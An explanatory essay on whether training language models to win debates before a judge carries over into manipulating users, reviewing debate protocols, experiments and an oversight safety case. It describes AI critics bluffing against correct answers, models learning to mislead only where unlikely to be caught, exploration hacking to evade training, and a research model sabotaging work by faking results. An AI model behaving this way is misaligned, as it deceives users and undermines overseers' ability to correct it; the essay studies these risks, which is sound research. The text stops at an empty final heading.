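# Does training AI to win debates before a judge make it manipulate its users?

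## How debate training works, and what carrying over to users would mean

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot easily check. Two models argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge's verdict determines each model's reward. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have produced, and ordinary training from human feedback relies on this. On harder questions this ability fails, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to find alone. In a debate, the opposing model has a reason to look for that flaw, because it is rewarded for winning.

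But the reward goes to whichever side convinces the judge. A model trained this way for a long time may have learned to find true answers and explain them well, or to sound right even when it is wrong. The difference matters to people who later use the model for ordinary tasks, because their conversations usually have no opponent to object.

### One debate, from question to reward

In the original game, both models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday, where one model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The model backing Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of objection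 and reply until it reaches a statement the judge can assess unaided, rather than covering everything relevant to the choice.

In a later version of debate, a proposer gives a single answer and a critic argues against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on this game, using competition-style mathematics problems. One of the debates they print is about a problem that asks for every x for which log₂x, 1 + log₄x and log₈4x are consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, meaning that each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio.

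The proposer wrote y for log₂x, which turns the three terms into y, 1 + y/2 and (2 + y)/3. In a geometric sequence the square of the middle term equals the product of its neighbours. That condition gives y² − 4y − 12 = 0, so y is 6 or −2, and x is 64 or 1/4. The proposer checked both values and separately ruled out x = 1, where the first term is zero.

The critic attacked this solution even though it was correct. It accused the proposer of contradicting itself by introducing the squaring rule for sequences with a nonzero first term and then applying it to all values of y. The critic claimed that the proposer had therefore not shown 64 and 1/4 to be the only solutions. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a bluff. The judge rechecked the algebra, confirmed that 0, 1 and 2/3 cannot form a geometric sequence because zero times any ratio is zero, and sided with the proposer.

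Kenton and colleagues turn verdicts into rewards by sampling the judge eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward is its share of the eight votes, and the critic's reward is the remaining share, so if the proposer wins six votes, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. A critique that exceeds the word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess, and a badly formatted turn receives a negative reward instead of its share of the votes. Apart from these penalties, the two rewards always add up to one, so each side can gain only what the other loses, which makes debate a constant-sum game. Subtracting a half from each reward gives the zero-sum game of the 2018 proposal without changing the best strategies.

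This calculation doesn't use the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key, but in their debate runs they deliberately used it only to measure training progress, because anyone with an answer key can train on it directly, without a debate. A false objection can therefore be rewarded. Suppose the bluff about the geometric sequence had swayed three of the eight sampled verdicts. The critic would have received a reward of 0.375, and if its alternative replies had received less, training would have made such bluffs more likely.

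### What the training changes

Kenton and colleagues' method trains only the debaters. At each training step, the software picks one turn of a debate at random and plays the debate normally up to that point. The model being trained then writes several versions of that turn, and the debate continues from each one to a verdict. The update adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, according to the reward each version earned. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stay fixed. It cannot learn from its mistakes, so a trick that works on it once will probably keep working. Winning because the judge makes an error, and not because the debater is right, is called judge hacking.

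A human judge might get better with practice. But human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict people's verdicts and having it judge most of the debates. This brings back the problem of a judge with exploitable errors.

Both debaters can be the same model. In this setup, called self-play, the model trains against copies of itself, as systems that play Go and chess have done. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, a single set of weights plays both roles, and the prompt determines which one. About half of each training batch trains the model as a proposer and the other half trains it as a critic.

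The question about users arises mainly because the same model is trained as both proposer and critic. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody needs to run the debate after training, because the model can simply state its answer. The user would then get that answer from a model that has also been trained extensively to attack solutions, many of them correct. (If the proposer is right three times in four, three quarters of the solutions the critic attacks are correct.) A developer could train the critic as a separate model and release only the proposer, though this would take twice the memory. It would also remove only part of the worry, since the proposer is rewarded for the judge's approval too. Kenton and colleagues evaluated their model on mathematics problems, not in open conversation, and they leave the connection between debate training and persuasion or deception to future work.

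Some debate experiments do not change a model's weights. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had pairs of models argue for opposite answers to questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. They strengthened debaters mainly with best-of-N, generating N candidate arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. They measured persuasiveness by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks the debater's answer, whether or not it is correct. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer, and it need not rise when a debater's win rate does.

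Khan and colleagues also assigned the sides, so one debater in every pair had to defend a wrong answer. In the 2018 game, the models choose their own answers, so a model that knows the truth can argue for it. The one-answer game falls between these designs, because the proposer chooses its answer but the critic is rewarded only when the judge rejects that answer.

Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions the model with no opponent present. The assigned answer is correct in half of the cases.

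### Good reasons and manipulation

Whether greater persuasiveness is a fault depends on how the model persuades. A model that convinces more people because it lays out its evidence more clearly has become more useful to them. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how each works. They define persuasion as any attempt to shape a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion does this by supplying "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's ability to decide for themselves. Deception is the form of manipulation that instils false beliefs. Other forms,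 such as exploiting someone's guilt, may leave all their beliefs accurate.

These definitions apply to a model's outputs and do not require intent, so we can call a message manipulative without settling whether a language model intends anything.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish between harm caused by the process of persuasion and harm caused by its outcome. Honest reasons can lead someone to a bad decision if an important fact is missing. In their example, a person follows sound nutritional advice and feeds a child a meal containing something the child is allergic to. Manipulation can also lead someone to a true belief. Judge accuracy in debate therefore does not measure manipulation. If a critic frightened the judge into rejecting an answer that happened to be wrong, the verdict would still count as accurate.

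The distinction is hard to draw in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. In their example, a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames a client about their body in the same session. Judge hacking also overlaps with manipulation but isn't the same thing. Model judges tend to favour longer arguments, so both Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues limit length. A critic that wins by writing at great length has hacked the judge, but a person might just stop reading. Conversely, flattery might work on a lonely user but not on a judge who is checking algebra. Judge hacking during training is therefore a reason for concern about users, but it doesn't measure what would happen to them.

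### Skill transfer and propensity transfer

"Carrying over" might mean two different things. In skill transfer, a model uses persuasive tactics it learned in one setting when someone gives it a persuasive task in another. In propensity transfer, a model trained to persuade starts trying to influence people even though nobody has asked it to.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) give an example of skill transfer in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Another model played the juror, and the reward depended on how much more the juror came to favour conviction. No defence counsel replied, so the setup was closer to consultancy than to debate. After training, the models also invented more facts when cast as a house seller or a nutritionist,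 roles they had not trained on.

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) give an example of propensity transfer in *Emergent Persuasion*. They fine-tuned a small open model on about a thousand arguments on harmless topics, after filtering out deceptive ones. They then had it talk with a simulated user who doubted some claim, without telling it to persuade. On most kinds of topic, the fine-tuned model tried to change the user's mind more often than the original model did.

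Chang and colleagues adapted their test from Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), *It's the Thought that Counts*. That paper defines a persuasion attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. Counting attempts makes sense because a message that fails with one listener may work on another. The standard test in that paper instructs the model to persuade, so it measures willingness to comply with that instruction. To test for propensity transfer, Chang and colleagues had to remove the instruction.

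Evidence of skill transfer is not evidence of propensity transfer, because the experimenter supplies the goal. When Wei and colleagues cast a model as a house seller, the role already calls for persuasion, so the experiment tests only how the model persuades. The result would matter a good deal to customers of a shop whose chatbot is instructed to sell, but it is much less informative about what happens when someone asks a general-purpose assistant to explain a pension scheme. Evidence of propensity transfer is not evidence of skill transfer either. Chang and colleagues counted attempts to persuade, and a model that makes more attempts need not be more convincing or more dishonest in them.

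A test built around contested opinions could easily miss one way that debate training might carry over to users. In a longer version of Kenton and colleagues' game, the proposer gets a further turn and is told to argue as hard as it can against the critique. Suppose a user asks a debate-trained model whether a contract clause is enforceable, gets a wrong answer, and expresses some doubt. If the model then defends its answer the way it defends a solution before the judge, the user would see what looks like an ordinary explanation. This is propensity transfer, because the user wanted advice, not advocacy.

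### How a user's conversation differs from a debate

The most obvious difference is that a user hears only one side, with no opponent to challenge it. In a debate, a model of similar ability reads each argument and is rewarded for exposing its flaws. The nearest experimental counterpart to the user's situation is consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, but even there the judge has two candidate answers to compare and is expected to ask probing questions.

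The judge may also have a way to check the evidence. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a tool that compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified if it matches, and they told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Kenton and colleagues' judge had no such tool, but it could redo the algebra, and they told it to reject any solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it. A user who receives a plausible reference to a study or a court ruling often has neither a tool to verify it nor instructions to reject unproven claims.

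Kenton and colleagues also warn the judge in its prompt that the critic has been instructed to find flaws even in a correct solution, and they tell the judge to ignore persuasive language. Users of an assistant normally get no such warning and have little reason to discount what it writes.

The listener also wants something different. A judge reads a short transcript to rule on it (Khan and colleagues capped transcripts at 900 words), while a user comes for help, may return many times, and may disclose a great deal. El-Sayed and colleagues list trust and rapport among the things that make people more open to persuasion, by good means or bad. They add that in a long exchange a system can adapt to each reply and shift a person's views in steps too small to notice.

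Some differences between a debate and an ordinary conversation favor the user. An ordinary conversation has no verdict to win, so the model isn't rewarded for convincing users unless the developer later trains it on their reactions. It also has no prompts mentioning an opponent and a judge, and the model might drop its debating tactics if they depend on those cues. The user can get a second opinion elsewhere or ask the model to attack its own answer, which its training as a critic should have made it better at doing. Irving and colleagues suggested that a trained model could simulate a debate before answering, which would restore some of the opposition that the user lacks.

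## Why debate might teach honesty, and why the lesson might not hold without an opponent

The case for debate training depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If they are right, a debater who lies will usually lose to an equally skilled opponent, so training that rewards winning will favour honesty. They treat this as an empirical claim, which may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. Even where it holds, it applies only to debates in which an opponent can respond.

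### Why a lie should lose

Irving and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with the question of how many primes there are below a million. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but has no time to test them all. The proposer states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the critic names that half. The proposer then splits it in the same way. After about twenty splits only one number remains, and the judge tests it. If the critic can count, the proposer therefore loses exactly when the total is false.

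They generalise this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A judge who can do only quick checks can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by reading one model's answer and supporting evidence. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since no real model plays perfectly.

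A Nash equilibrium is a state of play in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. If refuting a lie is easier than lying, two liars are not in equilibrium, because either could win more often by exposing the other. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium both trained models try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that self-play will find such an equilibrium.

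Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. One debater named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge that saw only those pixels. The judge, a small image classifier, identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of games. In those games the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. When the liar could change its answer during play and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, the honest side won only 74.4%. The debaters were a search procedure with full access to the judge, so the experiment is evidence about which strategy wins but provides little evidence about what a model would learn. It was also limited in that neither side could lie about a pixel.

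Debaters can mislead a judge without stating anything false. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a model in which each side may reveal one true fact per round, and the side whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate is rewarded. The correct answer wins if there are at least as many rounds as relevant facts, because either side can then reveal everything that matters, but it can lose in a shorter debate. Suppose a buyer asks whether most of three surveyors judged a house to be sound, and two of them did. If each debater may reveal only one report, the judge sees one favourable report and one unfavourable one, and doesn't know what the third says. The judge's estimate is 50%, so a debater who answered "50%" beats one who answered "yes". With a second round, the debater who answered "yes" can reveal both favourable reports and win.

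### Flaws that neither side can find

The prime-counting debate also depends on the critic knowing which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates between people about physics problems, where the critic often didn't know which part of an argument was wrong. A dishonest debater could build a long argument out of plausible steps, at least one of them false, without either side knowing which. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. To make one, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats.

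Their simplified example uses RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A quick test proves that it has prime factors, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some chosen value and none above it. One of the two statements must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which, so refuting this lie is much harder than telling it. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool anyone, because the two sides' arguments look too different. They found the physics versions much harder to distinguish from honest arguments.

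*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the false step. The proposer breaks its argument into steps, and the critic estimates the probability that each one is true. The proposer then has to pick a step and say whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low, and it earns reward in proportion to the error. If one step in a hundred is false and neither side can tell which, the critic can give every step a 99% chance of being true. The proposer will almost certainly pick a true step, where the estimate is off by one percentage point, so hiding the flaw earns it almost nothing.

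The new rules work only for arguments that small errors don't overturn, a property Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a few bad studies don't change the majority, but if only 50 out of 99 do, one bad study can reverse it. A proposer whose only argument is unstable loses even when the conclusion is true.

If arguments are stable, the models can answer the questions their arguments raise, and the critic responds as well as it can, the proposer's best strategy is to answer nearly all questions correctly. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with a protocol in which honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. In one example, a proposer claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support a statement, when at most half do. At least a quarter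 of the papers it cites must then fail to support the statement, so a critic who checks one of them at random has at least a one-in-four chance of catching the lie. If the debate is repeated, the proposer is unlikely to escape detection. Both proofs assume that the human judgments at the end of the debate are correct.

### What the 2018 paper worried about

Irving and colleagues respond to an objection they title "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They concede that debate sounds like training for deception, but argue that the obvious remedy, rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, would make matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty that can be scored automatically, so the two models could agree on consistent lies and both collect the reward. Competition gives each model a reason to expose the other. They add that models trained by ordinary reinforcement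 learning can also learn to fool their reward functions. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that debate isn't uniquely risky.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) challenges the preference for rivalry with a formal model of learning from debates, in which opposed debaters can do worse than cooperating ones. It also shows that a little noise in the judge's feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately. Anyone arguing for cooperation would still need to address the worry that the debaters could collude.

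Another of the 2018 objections is that no practical system reaches perfect play. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to perfect play will sometimes miss an argument without trying to mislead, though they call this hope "far from a solid argument". Much depends on the judge's instructions, especially on whether the judge rewards a good case more than an exposed flaw. Training might also repeat a cycle. Once both debaters are honest, they get no practice at catching lies and may forget how, so one can then go back to lying and win for a while.

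A reward that depends only on who wins may encourage debaters to gamble. A Go player who is behind has good reason to start a risky fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. Irving and colleagues point out that a debater who expects to lose with an honest case may likewise try a misleading one. They suggest graded scores as a possible remedy, because a gamble that lowers the average result would then also lower the reward.

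Irving and colleagues also consider a debater that tries to talk the judge into something dangerous. They suggest keeping statements short, so that the manipulation needs several turns and the opponent can win by pointing it out. The judge is safer if debaters stay honest throughout training and if the debate can correct one that suddenly stops being honest. But they expect this protection to be fragile under large disturbances if it depends only on the debaters' habits. An ordinary conversation has no opponent, so those habits are the user's only protection.

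### What each design pays for

In a section headed "No one is forced to lie", Irving and colleagues say they are optimistic partly because debaters can choose their own answers. If both models think Alaska is the better holiday, both can say so. Neither is assigned to fool the judge, and the judge can penalise misleading statements that the other side exposes. They hope debaters will learn to convince the judge by raising subtle points the judge had missed, rather than by "misleading salesmanship".

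Letting models choose a side doesn't ensure that they argue for what they believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models tended to choose the judge's side even though they knew that the judge's stated outlook conflicted with their own earlier answers. If both debaters pander to a judge's mistaken belief, neither has a reason to correct it. The paper also reports that the models were more persuasive when they defended their own prior views, although their arguments against those views scored higher for quality in direct comparisons.

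Other designs assign each debater a side. Irving and colleagues did this in the digit experiment to test their claim that honesty is the best strategy, which must be true if the honest side beats every liar. But when assigned sides are used in training, a model told to defend a wrong answer cannot get more reward by switching to the right one, so it is rewarded only for making the judge believe something false. Kenton and colleagues note that Radhakrishnan (2023) and Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained debaters this way, with a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer.

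In Kenton and colleagues' game, the reward pushes the critic to attack even correct solutions, as the bluff about the geometric sequence illustrated. They tried two prompts for the critic under the same reward rule. The "Honest Broker" prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, while the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt told it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. A critic that obeyed the first prompt and confirmed a correct solution would earn almost nothing. Critics in some training runs have learned to raise spurious objections.

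For users, the important difference between these designs is what the model practises. If debaters choose their own sides, training rewards dishonesty only when the other debater or the judge fails to catch it. If sides are assigned, half of the roles require dishonesty and training rewards it. In the one-answer game, the critic has more occasions to mislead as the proposer improves.

### A toy example

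Some invented numbers show how an opponent changes the incentive. Suppose that an honest argument convinces the judge 60% of the time. A misleading argument convinces the judge 80% of the time if nobody exposes it, but only 10% of the time if the critic does. If the probability of exposure is p, the misleading argument succeeds at a rate of

0.8(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.8 − 0.7p.

This equals 0.6 when p is 2/7, or about 29%. Honesty is the better strategy whenever p is higher than that, so the critic doesn't have to be perfect, but misleading is better if p is lower. With a 50% chance of exposure, for example, the misleading argument wins only 45% of the time.

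But exposure requires the critic to find the flaw and the judge to believe the critic. If each happens half the time, the probability of exposure is only 25%, and misleading wins 62.5% of debates. Bluffing critics also weaken the incentive. Suppose that false objections to honest arguments cut their success rate from 60% to 45%. Misleading then pays until the chance of exposure reaches 50%. (This assumes that the bluffs do no further damage to misleading arguments, which the critic can already attack on real grounds.)

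If there is no opponent and the listener cannot find the flaw alone, p is zero. The misleading argument then succeeds 80% of the time and the honest one 60%, so a developer who rewarded the model for convincing people would be rewarding it for misleading them. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. Judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants, who had no opponent, were more persuasive.

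### Three models with the same training record

The toy example shows which arguments earn reward, but not what a model learns from earning it. A model talking to a user has no verdict to win, so what it does depends on the dispositions it learned in training. If the critic exposed misleading arguments often enough during training for honest ones to do best, at least three kinds of model would argue honestly in those debates and earn the same rewards.

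A model that has learned to argue honestly everywhere would give users the same kind of answer it gives a judge, and its practice at finding flaws might make it more willing to mention weak points in its own advice.

Another model has learned to mislead when it is unlikely to be caught. It was honest in training because a critic was usually there to catch it. With users, it would be least honest about things they can't check, such as the case law on a contract clause, and more honest if they said a solicitor would read the answer.

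The remaining possibility is a model that argues to win only when a prompt casts it as a debater. It argues honestly in training because honest arguments win there. A request to explain a pension scheme has no sides and no judge, so the model responds as it did before debate training. But if a request resembles a debate and has no opponent, such as an instruction to sell a product, the model might argue to win without an opponent to make honesty the winning strategy.

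Researchers could tell these models apart by separately varying whether the prompt resembles a debate and whether it says that someone will check the answer. If the model's honesty changes only with whether it is told of a check, it has learned to mislead when it is unlikely to be caught. If its honesty changes only with whether the prompt resembles a debate, it has learned honesty as part of a debating role. The consistently honest model would show neither effect. Reward curves and win rates from the debates cannot distinguish the models if they all make the same arguments there.

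Actual training would probably not reward the three exactly equally. In the toy example, suppose that on one question in five the critic has only a 10% chance of exposing a misleading argument, so misleading wins 73% of the time on those questions. A model that could recognise them, and misled only there, would win 62.6% of debates overall, against 60% for the consistently honest model. So training rewards selective dishonesty where critics have blind spots. But a model has to predict its critic fairly well to exploit those blind spots, and earlier training may already have given it honest habits that such a small advantage would not displace. The argument from equilibrium doesn't show which of these outcomes to expect. Irving and colleagues did not design debate to keep behaviour stable in new settings, and they expected developers to need other methods for that.

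### Keeping the opponent after training

The most detailed attempt to carry honesty from training into use is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which proposes continuing the debates while the model is in use. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The setting here is an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy of the model runs experiments in an offline datacentre and sends back a research paper. Another copy, the "oracle", discusses research with the staff and cannot run code. The main danger the sketch addresses is that the research copy might sabotage the work, for instance by faking results.

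To make Buhl and colleagues' four-claim argument, a developer must first show that training has brought the model close to its best possible play. A model could prevent this by exploration hacking, which means never trying certain high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, posted the argument on a forum, one commenter argued that a complete solution would be nearly as hard as aligning AI in general.

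The next claim is that a model playing close to its best gives wrong answers in at most a small, known share of cases. This claim depends on a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, such as prover-estimator debate, and on judges without serious systematic biases. Another commenter on the forum post expected two superhuman debaters to end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge". An author replied that they too were unsure whether honesty would win, but thought it had a better chance than in debates between people. In a debate that keeps narrowing to one disputed point, a debater can lose because of a single manipulative step and can't hide that step among many other claims.

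The developer must then show that the error rate stays low once the model is in use. A model that played honestly in training may behave differently in a new setting, or may only have been pretending. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose to debate every answer the oracle gives and every action the research copy takes, on questions such as whether the answer is true, and to retrain the model regularly on the results. This would make misleading no safer in use than in training, which matters if the model misleads whenever it is safe to.

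The last claim is that the company can tolerate the remaining errors, because sabotage should take many bad actions, more than the model could get past the debates before the datacentre is reset. Buhl and colleagues say current techniques do not support a strong argument of this kind, and they present the sketch mainly as a guide to the research still needed.

The sketch doesn't cover ordinary chat. The oracle is the part of the sketch closest to a public assistant, and Buhl and colleagues say that it needs a separate argument covering persuasion, blackmail, misleading advice and overreliance. Even the oracle only answers monitored staff about AI research, in a domain that excludes value judgements, whereas members of the public ask about their marriages and how to vote. One bad answer about a drug dose can also do serious harm, but the sketch relies on a setting where a few errors don't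 matter much.

A developer could still hold debates about a random sample of conversations after they end, and retrain the model on the results. If the model couldn't tell which conversations would be sampled, this would put some pressure on it to be honest in all of them. But the judge would need to know enough about each user's circumstances to recognise bad advice, and the retraining wouldn't help users the model had already misled.

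The question under debate would also have to change. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and they acknowledge that debating whether a paper contains untrue claims may miss true statements that mislead. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a related gap in a protocol where one debater reports a probability for each step of a computation and the other may challenge it. Because the judge tolerates small errors, the first debater can shift its reports slightly and still win. These shifts can carry information about an unrelated matter, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even though the verdict is right. The calculation measures how much information the reports reveal, not whether anyone's beliefs change. Their broader concern is that an honest debater can still choose which true things to mention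 and how to frame them. A chat assistant recommending a savings account could likewise leave out a better one, and a debate about whether its statements were true would not reveal the omission.

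## Experiments on whether more persuasive debaters lead judges to the truth

If a lie is harder to defend than to refute, making both debaters more persuasive should help the honest one more, and judges should be right more often. Khan and colleagues tested this prediction in 2024 using debates about science-fiction stories, and most later experiments build on theirs. They relied mainly on best-of-N sampling and did not change the models' weights, so their results show which arguments win but not what a model learns from being rewarded for winning.

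### Debates about stories the judge could not read

The questions came from a reading test on stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. The two wrote at the same time in each of three rounds, so neither could reply to an argument until the next round. A consultant got twice as many words per round, so that the judge had about the same amount to read in both formats.

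Besides best-of-N, Khan and colleagues tried having one model write several criticisms of a draft argument. The debater then revised the draft using the most helpful criticism. Best-of-N produced more persuasive debaters than this method did. The model that chose the arguments couldn't read the story either, so it had to judge them by how convincing they sounded to someone without the text.

The main results come from GPT-4-Turbo debaters and consultants that used the best of 16 candidate arguments:

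| What the judge had to go on | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Guessing would give 50%. When the model judge could read the whole story, it scored 92.5%.

The 21 human judges had passed a training and screening phase, and they gave 953 verdicts in the final test. Some could question the debaters between rounds, but this didn't make them more accurate. The judges also stated how confident they were. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. The human judges tended to be underconfident after a debate, whereas the model judges were overconfident.

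Khan and colleagues tested how persuasiveness affects judges' accuracy by building 20 debaters from four language models, with different amounts of selection among candidate arguments. They rated each debater's persuasiveness in a tournament, then had it debate a copy of itself on new questions. The judge was right more often when the debaters had higher ratings. In consultancy, the judge was right less often when the consultant was more persuasive.

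### Why persuasive consultants made judges worse

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for arguing correct answers, C, and another for arguing wrong ones, W. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins, so

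judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(C − W)/400)).

When the two ratings are equal, accuracy is 50%. A gap of 200 points between them gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 76%. Accuracy depends only on this gap, so a debater that gains 300 points on both sides becomes far more persuasive without making the judge any more or less accurate. Accuracy rose in the story debates because more persuasive debaters also had a wider gap.

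Consultancy needs a different sum. Half of the consultants argue for the correct answer and half for the wrong one. If the judge accepts a share c of the correct answers and a share w of the wrong ones, then

judge accuracy = ½c + ½(1 − w) = ½ + ½(c − w).

Suppose a consultant at first convinces the judge of 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so the judge is right 70% of the time. After best-of-N, the consultant convinces the judge of 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. Its average success rate has risen from 60% to 80%, but the judge's accuracy has fallen to 60%. This is because the consultant's success rate rose by 30 points for wrong answers and only 10 for correct ones.

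These numbers are invented, but Khan and colleagues found the same pattern. Khan and colleagues suggest that training from human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones. This left more room for selection to improve the arguments for wrong answers, perhaps by picking out deceptive approaches that the models seldom took by default.

Part of the decline came from a gullible judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher on a follow-up study says that Khan's model judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Given its 54% accuracy, that would mean it accepted roughly 94% of the correct answers and 86% of the wrong ones. Human judges did better, but consultants arguing for wrong answers misled them too. Their most common mistake in consultancy was failing to get the consultant to reveal the quotations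 that would have undermined its case.

A user's position is closest to that of a consultancy judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also points out. The comparison is pessimistic, since an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to defend a wrong answer half the time. Still, the encouraging half of Khan and colleagues' result comes from debate, a format users don't have.

### What gave the correct side its advantage

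The story debates helped judges find the truth in ways that other settings might not, partly through a tool that marked real quotations as verified. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only arguments, accuracy fell because the wrong side could invent things more easily. Accuracy rose above its usual level when judges saw only the quotations, so the debaters' own arguments, on balance, helped the wrong side.

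Stronger debaters also used more and longer verified quotations, so much of the link between persuasiveness and accuracy may come from better choice of evidence. A skilled debater finds the passages that support its answer, and the correct answer usually has more of them. Transcripts of the debates that human judges got wrong support this explanation, since the most common cause of error was a weak case from the correct side, usually with badly chosen quotations. Khan and colleagues accept that their result depends on evidence the judge can verify. They write that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which its answer was right.

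The models' earlier training also helped, because debaters with the wrong answer often conceded. Khan and colleagues reduced this by rewriting the prompts and picking wrong answers that were easier to defend, but they say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use debate for training. If some of the correct side's advantage came from the models' reluctance to argue for falsehoods, rewarding a model for winning could weaken that reluctance, which would shrink the gap between the two ratings.

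### Training the debaters to win

Ansh Radhakrishnan's progress update on an early attempt to train debaters (Anthropic, 2023) described a set-up in which debaters learn by self-play and the judge learns from questions with known answers. Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude to debate in a single turn, but did not find a significant rise in judge accuracy.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that training debaters to win made judges more accurate. They started with an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, small even for its time, and first taught it to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. Then they trained it by self-play on the same kind of story questions, without using the correct answers. At each turn the model wrote two versions of its speech, and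 the software continued the debate from each. The judge's confidence in the model's side at the end of the debate determined each version's score. The update then made the higher-scoring version more likely, by an amount that depended on the difference between the scores.

An ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time before any consultancy training, even though half the consultants were wrong. So Arnesen and colleagues also fine-tuned the judge on human judges' verdicts until its confidence roughly matched how often it was right.

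Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, a small gain but far too consistent across 433 test questions to be chance. Accuracy rose both on questions where the original model would have chosen to defend the correct answer and on those where it would have chosen the wrong one. This partly answers the worry about reluctance. Training to win did not remove the correct side's advantage, at least in a small model after a fairly short run.

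A separate model trained as a consultant also became more convincing, and the judge accepted its position about half the time, up from 36%. The judge's accuracy showed no trend, but the consultancy formula implies that the model still got better at persuading it of wrong answers. If accuracy holds steady while the overall success rate rises by 14 points, success with correct and wrong answers must each rise by about 14 points. Assuming accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, the consultant's success with wrong answers would have nearly doubled, from about 18% to about 32%. The judge was no less accurate overall because it also accepted more correct answers.

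### Better evidence or better refutation

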